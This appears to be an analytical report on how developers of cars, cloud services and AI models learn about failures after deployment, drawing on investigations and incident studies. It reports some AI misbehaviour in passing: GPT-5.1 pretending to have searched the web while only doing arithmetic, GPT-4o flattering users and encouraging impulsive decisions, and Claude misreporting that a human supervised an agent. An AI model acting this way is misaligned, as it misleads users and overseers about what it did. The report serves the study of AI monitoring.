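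Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after 13 days, from the driver's post on an online forum that Ford's staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days, when NTSB contacted it for details. A state police officer had asked NTSB whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

Ford had data from these cars. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, though owners can opt out later. Two data programs were running on the San Antonio car. Telematic One records the car's speed, location and BlueCruise status every second and sends them to Ford in batches. Its data ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. In a random sample of cars, Telematic Two tracks whether drivers are watching the road. Its last reading came six seconds before impact. Neither program sends airbag data, so Ford did not learn from them that the car had crashed.

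The Philadelphia car also had a third program, connected to an optional feature that calls emergency services through the driver's phone. The car started the call about two seconds after the crash and completed it about seven minutes later. The data Ford collected from this program included the airbag deployment but not whether BlueCruise was on. Telematic Two also recorded data from the car. If Ford had routinely matched the two sets of records, it might have suspected a BlueCruise crash within days instead of hearing about it from the NTSB a month later.

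Ford therefore had permission to collect data and a working connection to the cars, but no system for spotting these crashes. This suggests that how much a developer learns depends both on its data rights and on whether someone has decided which events to look for and built a way to detect them.

Even with complete data, an engineer searching Ford's records for distracted drivers could have missed the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The car's monitoring system still rated him attentive, because a glance of 0.2 seconds reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone held up in front of her, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. An AI developer could miss failures in the same way if it searches for them using a classifier that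 makes the same mistakes as the model.

Investigators depended on Ford much more to diagnose the crashes than to discover them. The police knew about the crashes within minutes, but NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had to decrypt data from parts that investigators removed from the cars, but the main BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but its hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived, and NTSB couldn't determine what had gone wrong.

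The way Ford heard about these two crashes was not unusual. Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16, and telematics for only two. One of those two involved a system Ford was still testing, and according to the written description of the other, the driver told Ford about it. The source of 11 reports is unknown.

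NTSB also compared manufacturers over the same period:

| Reports filed | Number of manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 9 |
| 10 to 31 | 8 |
| 60 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 2,439 | 1 (Tesla) |

Tesla filed about 85% of all the reports, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics. NTSB concluded that other manufacturers were probably missing crashes, given how common Level 2 features have become.

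But telematics may not explain the whole gap, as NHTSA had already concluded. The 17% of Tesla's reports that came from other sources amount to about 415 crashes, nearly as many as the roughly 430 that all other manufacturers together reported from every source, including their own telematics. Tesla's customers may use Level 2 features more, contact the company more readily or crash more often.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify their manufacturers of any crash that manufacturers must report. Ford could then learn of such crashes quickly even though its customers operate the cars.

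### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns and operates its robotaxis, so it could see much more than Ford. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

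Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. By Waymo's account, field monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

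During the same weeks, on 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) dates the incident to 22 September, so it may be the same case that Waymo says its monitoring identified.

It is unclear who understood the problem first. Waymo doesn't specify when in October its engineers found the cause, so they may have started looking before the regulator became involved or because it did. Waymo also says it determined only later that the September case was the first of its kind. Its monitoring may have recorded a car passing a bus without anyone realising that the new software was responsible.

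In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain how it had first learned of each incident and, if it had found the incident itself, to name the internal process that found it. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Together with the incident reports, those figures would show how often Waymo's cars failed.

The Austin school district in Texas found many of the violations by reviewing footage from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. It reviewed the footage after hearing about the Atlanta incident. Like Waymo, the district had recordings of the failures before it knew there was a problem. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing, but the footage showed violations going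 back to the first week of classes in August.

By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations. Waymo's recall form lists only 12 citations related to the fault across all the places where it operates. Some of the violations may not have led to citations, or Waymo may attribute some to other causes. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before August, the new software can't have caused them, and fixing that software might not prevent similar ones.

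The violations continued after Waymo began installing the correction. In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD told Waymo that five had occurred after the company assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may have been waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But the delay can't explain another violation on 1 December. The district's police chief cited that violation in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* as evidence that the problem remained.

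A remote worker's wrong answer led to a violation on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had corrected how its software gave way to school buses. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while students were boarding. If Waymo's monitoring accepted that answer as true, the trip would have looked normal in its records, but the district's cameras didn't depend on the answer.

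Waymo and the district also disagreed about how serious the violations were. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses carried students, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers do make the same mistake, and five of them passed the same bus on 12 January. A company that compares its cars with human drivers may know about a violation and still decide to keep the cars running.

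Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported a further school bus violation on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether Waymo's recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents had reportedly occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it and someone follows up.

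Waymo's control of its fleet helped it find a cause and update every car without involving owners. That control was much less useful for checking whether the update had worked, which became clearer from cameras Waymo didn't own.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also had detailed recordings of its cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

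Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's January 2024 report found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise therefore knew the most important part of the failure in less than a day.

Nobody from Cruise told the regulators about the dragging in those meetings. Staff intended to let the regulators see it for themselves in a video, but internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

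Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that employees had meant to deceive them in the meetings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Someone who read only Cruise's first report would have concluded that the company knew about the collision but not the dragging. Comparisons of AI developers based on disclosed failures can likewise underestimate what a developer knew.

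Running the cars also gave Cruise control over who saw the recordings. If another company had operated the cars under licence, both companies might have had the video, and either could have told regulators what it showed. But an operator that feared losing its permit might have kept the video from Cruise.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

Exchange Online is an email service that Microsoft both develops and operates. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's cryptographic signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, which a server accepts as proof that someone has signed in. Exchange Online accepted the forged tokens because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked them.

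The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the intrusion and published its report in 2024. It found that the State Department, a Microsoft customer, had detected the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day, about a month after the hackers began reading email. The department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log of which programs had opened which messages, and Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive licence.

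A customer with a cheaper licence couldn't have used the same alert, however skilled its security team. The security firm Volexity described working with one such victim and finding no sign of the intrusion in the available logs, even after Microsoft had warned the customer. In effect, Microsoft had charged customers extra for the records they needed to discover a failure in its own service. In July 2023 it agreed to provide more of these logs at no extra charge.

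The State Department had an advantage partly because its staff could tell that a program reading their email was unusual for them, while Microsoft had to find the same activity among all its customers' traffic. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the customer had a better chance of recognising the failure even though Microsoft ran the servers. The same could be true of a hospital that uses an AI model, but only if the hospital keeps its own records.

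After the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft identified the stolen key, stopped the service from accepting it and searched for other victims, none of which a customer could have done. This is good evidence that operating a service helps a developer diagnose and correct a failure, even when it doesn't help the developer discover it.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft for failing to detect on its own the theft of such an important key. It also criticised how Microsoft explained the theft. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely account of how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft told the Board in November that the account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

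Intrusions are unusually hard to notice because intruders try to hide them, so the Exchange Online case may make operators look worse at finding failures than they normally are. When a model gives the wrong dose, nobody is hiding the mistake, and a reviewer who knows the subject can spot it by reading the answer.

### Which failures get an investigation

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often developers find their own failures. Investigators choose cases that are severe, that have attracted public attention or in which a company appears to have reported badly. They rarely examine faults that a developer finds and corrects quickly.

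This can greatly distort the findings. Suppose there are 1,000 serious failures in services that developers run themselves. Developers are the first to notice 900 of them, and outsiders are the first to notice the other 100. Investigators examine only nine of the 900, because the developers dealt with most of them quietly, but 30 of the 100, because victims and journalists demanded answers. Outsiders would then have noticed first in 30 of the 39 investigated failures, or 77%, but in only 10% of all the failures.

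Waymo's monitoring and reporting seem to have worked well in a case outside the school bus investigations. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). NTSB found that a remote worker at Waymo had called 911 after the collision, which left the child with minor injuries. Investigators took an interest because a car had hit a child.

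Waymo also appears to have dealt with a problem in freeway construction zones before anyone forced it to. Its safety committee began reviewing incidents on 20 April 2026, and the company restricted freeway driving before deciding on a recall in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This review is public because US law requires carmakers to explain their recalls. An AI developer would usually have no duty to publish a similar review.

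There is also a bias in the other direction, because failures that nobody notices don't get investigated. If developers and outsiders both miss many failures, even a complete collection of investigations would make developers look better informed than they are. The two biases could be very different in size, so they may not cancel out.

Investigators also depend on the companies for much of their evidence. Waymo wrote the chronology in its own recall form, Cruise paid for the fullest account of its conduct, and Ford decrypted the data from its cars. Such evidence can still be useful, since the account Cruise paid for was damaging to Cruise. But Waymo's statement that its monitoring found the first school bus case deserves more caution than the district's videos.

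The cases are better at disproving general claims. The Exchange Online intrusion shows that an operator doesn't always discover a failure before its customers do, and Cruise's conduct shows that a developer may know about a failure and leave it out of a report. Three people died in the two Ford crashes and the police attended both, yet Ford took weeks to find out. Ford would probably have been even less likely to hear about a less serious failure, such as a car using BlueCruise scraping a barrier.

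## What measurement studies of enterprise software found

Ordinary failures are rarely investigated, but software companies have counted them, in one case by the billion. Their studies give a better idea of how often a developer learns of a failure. Many of the most detailed studies come from Microsoft, which sells software that customers run on their own computers and also runs large online services itself.

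### Crash reports from a billion computers

Since 1999, Microsoft has collected reports of crashes on its customers' computers through a system called Windows Error Reporting. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009), in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, describe its first ten years, by the end of which about a billion computers had the reporting software. A report works like this:

1. A program crashes. Windows gives the crash a label, made mostly from the program's name and version and the position in the code where it failed.
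2. Windows asks the user for permission to report the crash, unless the user has already made a choice that covers all crashes.
3. The computer sends the label. In more than 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough data on crashes with that label, and the exchange ends there.
4. Otherwise, Microsoft's servers request more, usually a small extract from the computer's memory at the time of the crash.
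5. Software on the servers analyses the extract and groups crashes that probably have the same cause.

If Microsoft already has a fix, the user gets a link to it. An engineer who still can't find the cause can request more detail, such as log files, the next time anyone has the same crash. This saves much of the trouble faced by the engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's factory study, who had to drive back for facts they hadn't known they would need.

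Crash reports exposed bugs that other methods had missed. Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers had fixed more than 100,000 bugs with tools that analyse code without running it. Crash reports from people testing early versions then led them to another 5,000. The reports also revealed bugs in Windows NT and Office that had existed for more than five years and occurred too rarely to isolate in a laboratory.

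Some of the bugs were in products from other companies, more than 700 of which used the system. Microsoft once received many crash reports that seemed to come from a fault in Windows, but 96% of the affected computers had the same device driver (software that connects a piece of hardware) from another company, a far higher share than among all computers. That company eventually found the bug in its own code. By 2007, a processor manufacturer had found and documented a fault in one of its chips, but it did not know how often the fault occurred until it saw Microsoft's data. These suppliers were a step further from the user than Microsoft was, much like an AI developer whose model is part of another firm's product.

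Glerum and colleagues estimate from data on more than 100,000 computers that Windows XP users submitted 40% to 50% of error reports to Microsoft. On Vista, which also detected more kinds of error, the figure was 70% to 80%. They attribute the higher rate mainly to Vista letting users agree once to all future reports. Microsoft didn't operate these computers, but the share of reports it received from Vista was more than ten times the 5% of records that the developer of a licensed product received in the earlier numerical example.

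Companies could also send their employees' crash reports to a private server and pass on as many as they liked. Anthropic offered its business customers a similar arrangement in 2026, with the same drawback that the developer sees only what customers choose to share.

Glerum and colleagues worked at Microsoft and were assessing their own system, and some of their figures need care. Bugs reported by the system were about five times as likely to be fixed as those reported by people. The researchers attribute this to the technical detail in the automatic reports, but people may also report more problems that are trivial or hard to define. Counts of reports can also mislead, since one malware-infected computer sent 27,000. Still, Windows Error Reporting is strong evidence that a developer can learn about a great many failures without operating the deployment. It relied on users' consent and on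 failures that a computer could recognise without help.

### When the maker also runs the service

Microsoft can check whether its own servers are working without customers' permission. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined incidents at 306 Microsoft services during 2022. Automatic monitors, programs that track signals such as error rates and response times, detected 96.7% of the incidents. Customers and engineers reported most of the rest.

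This is a share of recorded incidents only, so it is weaker evidence for first-party operation than it looks. Suppose monitors found 967 incidents, people reported 33, and nobody noticed another 500. The monitors would then have found 64% of all incidents. Monitors also open incidents that turn out not to matter, and at many services engineers never investigated a large share of them.

Detection looked worse in a study of severe incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 high-severity incidents at one large service, which Satarin (2023), in slides with the same title, identifies as Microsoft Teams. Detection worked properly in 52% of the incidents and failed in about 36%, and the cause was unclear in the rest. Some monitors had bugs, and some failures had no monitor. These figures may understate how well Microsoft detected incidents overall,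 because an incident that a monitor catches early is less likely to become severe. The sample also excluded about 35% of incidents because their written reviews were incomplete.

Ganatra and colleagues looked more closely at why monitors miss things. They classified 579 repairs that engineers had made after incidents exposed possible gaps in monitoring:

| What was wrong | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
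| No monitor for this kind of failure, though the data existed | 40% |
| The necessary data was missing or unsuitable | 18% |
| The rule for raising an alert was wrong | 13% |
| A monitor existed but didn't cover this case | 10% |
| The monitor had a bug | 6% |
| Other problems, or not about monitoring after all | 13% |

The most common problem was that nobody had set up a monitor for data Microsoft already had. Ford had the same problem with its crash data, although it didn't operate the cars. When Microsoft's engineers added the missing monitors, 45% of them checked something specific to a single service, so a standard set would probably not have been enough.

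Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and 3.75 times as long to bring under control. Customers reported the failures that monitors couldn't catch, many of which would be hard for anyone to deal with, so a monitor would not necessarily have shortened each incident by that much.

A monitor can also work as intended and still miss a failure. In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues described "gray failure", in which a system is partly broken but its own checks don't show it. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists examples from their work, including random loss of network data and unreliable storage. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that passes every test run from inside its data centre while users outside spend an hour trying to get through an overwhelmed firewall. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk on gray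 failure in Microsoft's Azure cloud, call the underlying problem "differential observability", meaning that the operator's failure detectors may miss problems that affect customers' applications.

An operator can reduce this problem by looking beyond its own servers, either by testing its service from outside or by collecting data from users' devices. In 2023, too, a customer noticed an intrusion into Exchange Online that the operator had missed.

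But operators also record problems that users don't report. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared outage reports from users with cloud companies' own status pages. Four of the five major GitHub failures coincided with a burst of user reports, while many of the minor failures on the status pages did not. The comparison doesn't establish who noticed the major failures first. It also omits failures that the operators never published, so it may overstate how well the two sources agree.

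### Language models on Microsoft's servers

Two studies apply similar methods to AI services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, as mentioned earlier, but only 13.7% of incidents at Microsoft's other services.

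Part of the difference is probably due to the age of the generative AI services. Almost half were still in development or in preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools made for other kinds of software. These monitors were less varied and raised more false alarms (11.0%, compared with 3.8% elsewhere). These problems could diminish as the services mature.

Wrong output may be a longer-lasting problem. Of the severe incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through. The service returned this output without reporting an error, and users were often the ones who noticed the problem. Most of the other incidents were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, which ordinary monitors detect better.

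Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. In 115 of them (74%), automatic systems raised an alert before any customer reported the problem. Monitoring was weaker for models that received few requests, perhaps because a few errors aren't enough to trigger an alert.

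| Microsoft incidents | Share that monitors detected |
|---|---|
| 306 services, 2022 (Ganatra and colleagues) | 96.7% |
| Services without generative AI, 2020–24 (Chen and colleagues) | 86.3% |
| Generative AI services, 2020–24 (Chen and colleagues) | 61.7% |
| Severe incidents on an AI platform, 2025 (Ranganathan and colleagues) | 74% |

The studies in the last two rows covered different services and levels of severity, so the change between them may not reflect progress. The first two rows differ even though both describe mostly conventional services at the same company, which shows how much the result depends on which incidents are in the sample.

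The 2025 study also leaves out almost everything that would worry a doctor or a bank about an AI model. All 156 of its incidents came with an error code, the number a server returns when it can't complete a request. Only about five involved invalid output, and those were caused by misconfigured software. If a model had completed a request but given the wrong dose, there would have been no error code, and the mistake probably wouldn't have been recorded as an incident.

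Neither study compares developers that operate their own models with developers that license them to others. Microsoft hosted models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT models in the earlier study and Meta's Llama models in the later one. The results therefore concern what a host notices, which may differ from what the model's developer knows.

### Failures that return no error

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) distinguishes "loud" failures, which cause a crash or an error code, from "silent" ones, in which the server reports success and passes every standard health check. Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while testing software that connects applications to several AI providers. If two requests from the same conversation arrived together, each process read the history, added its own message and saved the result, so the one that finished second erased the other's message.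 The model then answered without part of the conversation, although every request returned a success code.

Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because they were testing how consistently models behave over a long conversation, and the scores fell when traffic was heavy. A user would have seen a slightly forgetful chatbot. Their catalogue shows that a silent failure can come from ordinary software around a model that is working correctly. It doesn't establish how common silent failures are, because it contains just five failures and Pandey and Singh work for a company in this business.

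In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how often failures trigger no alert. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 19 (53%) had triggered none and came to light through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. In one of the 19, Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy. The estimate is rough because Bajaj chose the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and similar sources, which are about as selective as accident investigations.

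Bajaj also distinguishes silent failures that a company could have detected with data it already had from those it could not have detected with any available signal. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's statements with its published fare rules. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has no such document to check most answers against.

Users can draw attention to failures that nobody thought to look for, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that complaints on social media favour problems that can go viral. A chatbot that praises an absurd business plan makes a better screenshot than one that understates a tax bill by 3%.

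### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known test of a licensed prediction system examined a model from Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software. The model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but independent researchers had published little about how well it worked.

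In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the sepsis model's scores with patients' outcomes during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

Wong's team found that the model assigned a higher risk to a random hospital stay with sepsis than to a random stay without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's documentation reported between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

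Many of the correct alerts also added little, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model on patients. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions of sepsis, and the results cover only one hospital system. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data. The published criticism may have prompted the revision, though Epic could also have been responding to feedback from other hospitals.

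Monitoring of the kind Microsoft uses would not have found this problem, because the software ran normally and a low score for a patient who later became ill looked like any other low score. The failure could be measured because the hospital eventually recorded who had developed sepsis. Anyone with both the scores and the diagnoses could have done the same analysis, including Epic if hospitals had shared them. If Epic had run the servers but seen only the scores, it could not have calculated the error rate.

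Hospitals don't always use this advantage. In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* on a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those obtained models from the company that supplied their health records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Wealthier hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to have done these checks. A developer that relies on its customers to test a model may therefore hear least from the hospitals with the fewest resources, even if the model works worst for those hospitals' patients.

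### Why a wrong answer is harder to report than a crash

Microsoft learned a lot through Windows Error Reporting from computers it didn't run, which suggests that developers can license their software and still learn about its failures. The studies of cloud services favour operating the software, because monitors caught most recorded incidents. Both results depend heavily on failures that software can recognise, and there are several reasons to doubt that they apply to a model's wrong answers.

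A crash is easy to recognise because the program stops. Programmers can make some silent failures equally obvious by checking for a result they know in advance. For example, Windows Vista kept a supply of memory filled with zeros, regularly checked a sample of it, and sent an error report if any digit had changed. These reports exposed faults in several kinds of hardware. An AI developer can likewise check that a model's computer code runs or that the figures in an invoice add up. The developer can't check most medical or legal advice this way, because it would need to know the right answer already.

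Crashes are also easy to group. If a bug stops Excel on 10,000 computers, most of the reports will point to the same position in the code, so an engineer can see that they belong together. The grouping is still imperfect. In a test version of PowerPoint, as many as 37% of reports may have ended up in the wrong group. Now suppose a language model sometimes misreads a decimal comma as a thousands separator. A German clinic complains about a dose, a French company about an invoice and a Brazilian bank about an interest rate. Nothing in the three complaints identifies a common cause, so the developer may treat each as an isolated mistake.

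Privacy is another obstacle. For nine crashes in ten, Microsoft needed only a label that contained no customer content. The evidence that a chatbot gave bad advice is usually the conversation, which may contain a diagnosis or a trade secret. Customers who would send a crash label might refuse to send a conversation, so an AI licensor could probably expect a far lower reporting rate for wrong answers than the 70% to 80% on Vista.

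A developer that runs its own deployment avoids part of this obstacle if it is allowed to read the logs. But the logged text alone often won't reveal a mistake, just as the sepsis model's scores didn't. The developer may learn more from a short record of what happened next, such as whether the pharmacist changed the dose, the bank reversed the charge, or the programmer deleted the code. This record could contain almost as little private content as a crash label, and a licensee could send it from servers the developer can't access.

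## What AI developers learned from services they run themselves

A developer that runs its own service can sometimes see what happened after an answer without asking a licensee. The user may complain in the next message or click the thumbs-down button, and the developer's servers keep a record of either for as long as its retention rules allow. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies of such records. They have also described failures they were slow to recognise in systems they ran themselves.

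### Sorting a million conversations

Nobody could read everything that people type into a popular chatbot, so Anthropic built a tool called Clio, in which its own model, Claude, reads the conversations and staff see only the patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude notes the main facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
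2. Software groups conversations that have similar descriptions.
3. Claude writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. The tool arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings, which staff can browse.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so expense is a weak reason for an operator to leave its logs unread.

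The published results come from a million conversations on the free and individual paid versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic's safety staff also use a less restricted form of Clio that lets them trace a group of conversations back to particular accounts. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. A licensor that heard only about individual conversations would have had no reason to suspect that the network existed.

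Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude scored how concerning each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared its scores with how often the classifiers had flagged each group of conversations. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless conversations, such as requests for help with a CV or discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed sexually explicit text in translation requests. An operator can therefore improve its monitors by checking one against another on real traffic. But the comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both make.

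Clio is much less useful for finding a wrong dose. It forms a group only when many conversations are similar, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss a single extreme case. If Claude gave bad advice about 100 different medicines, Clio would probably put those conversations in ordinary health groups, along with thousands in which the advice was good. Clio also can't show what people did after the chat.

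The published results leave out all business customers. Anthropic does run Clio on part of its own API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

### Whole sessions and separate requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to comparing two arrangements within one company. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and agents that other companies build and connect to Claude through the API. Anthropic runs the model in both cases but controls the application only in Claude Code.

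Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code and follow a piece of work from start to finish. Through the API, it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it studied separate "tool calls", the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a command or sending an email.

| | Claude Code | Agents using the API |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the application | Anthropic | The customer |
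| What Anthropic could follow | Whole sessions | Separate actions and their immediate context |
| Size of the main samples | 500,000 sessions | 998,481 actions |
| Range of uses | Overwhelmingly software engineering | Thousands of customers, with software engineering making up about half of actions |

Anthropic could see whole sessions, so it could measure how people supervise its agent, Claude. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures are fairly close to a record of failures, although users may also interrupt good work because they have changed their minds.

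Anthropic estimated from API data that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But when an agent ordered a financial trade, the company couldn't tell whether the trade was real. It also couldn't confirm its suspicion that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep. In Claude Code, Anthropic could see the user stop the agent two steps later and ask for the folder back. Through the API, Anthropic could see the instructions and conversation that led to the deletion, but the user's reaction might be in another request that Anthropic can't connect to the first, or in the customer's own software, which Anthropic never sees.

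A developer that sells access through an API lacks some of the same information as a licensor, even though every request passes through its machines. Customers could provide some of it by attaching the same random number to every request in a session, which would show which requests belong together without revealing anything about their content. A licensee could do the same in the records it shares.

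Anthropic did see a wider range of uses through its API than through Claude Code, which people used mostly for programming. Among API users, it found agents handling medical records, moving chemicals in laboratories and trading cryptocurrency. This supports the earlier argument that other companies' products expose a model to situations the developer's own product doesn't.

Both sets of figures depend on Claude's classifications, because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. When Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data, it found that Claude sometimes reported that a human was supervising an agent when none was. The study also excludes any group of API actions that comes from too few customers, so an unusual failure at a single hospital would not appear. It also does not count how often agents finished a task but got it wrong.

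### Putting a number on rare conversations

A developer with millions of users can estimate how often very rare events happen. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

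Even if licensees forwarded every worrying conversation, a licensor couldn't calculate rates like these unless they also reported their total use and all applied the same criteria to pick out those conversations.

Small detection errors can distort estimates of rare events, though. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches all 500 but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. It would flag about 1,500 messages, three times the true number. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results significantly.

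These rates also describe users' states of mind, not the model's mistakes. To find the mistakes, OpenAI had clinicians grade the model's answers, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a developer can't get an exact failure rate even if it has every conversation.

OpenAI also uses past conversations to test new models. Its researchers described the method in December 2025. They remove identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, delete the last answer and have a new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the result for misbehaviour. The researchers used this method to study "calculator hacking", their name for GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

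Real conversations are useful for testing because they contain requests that the developer wouldn't have invented. A developer that licenses its model to others and can't see their conversations has to guess what people ask. But when a new model is tested on an old conversation, the user can't react to the new answer. If the model gives advice that sounds fine but leads the user into trouble three messages later, the test ends too early to show it.

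### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before and after the release.

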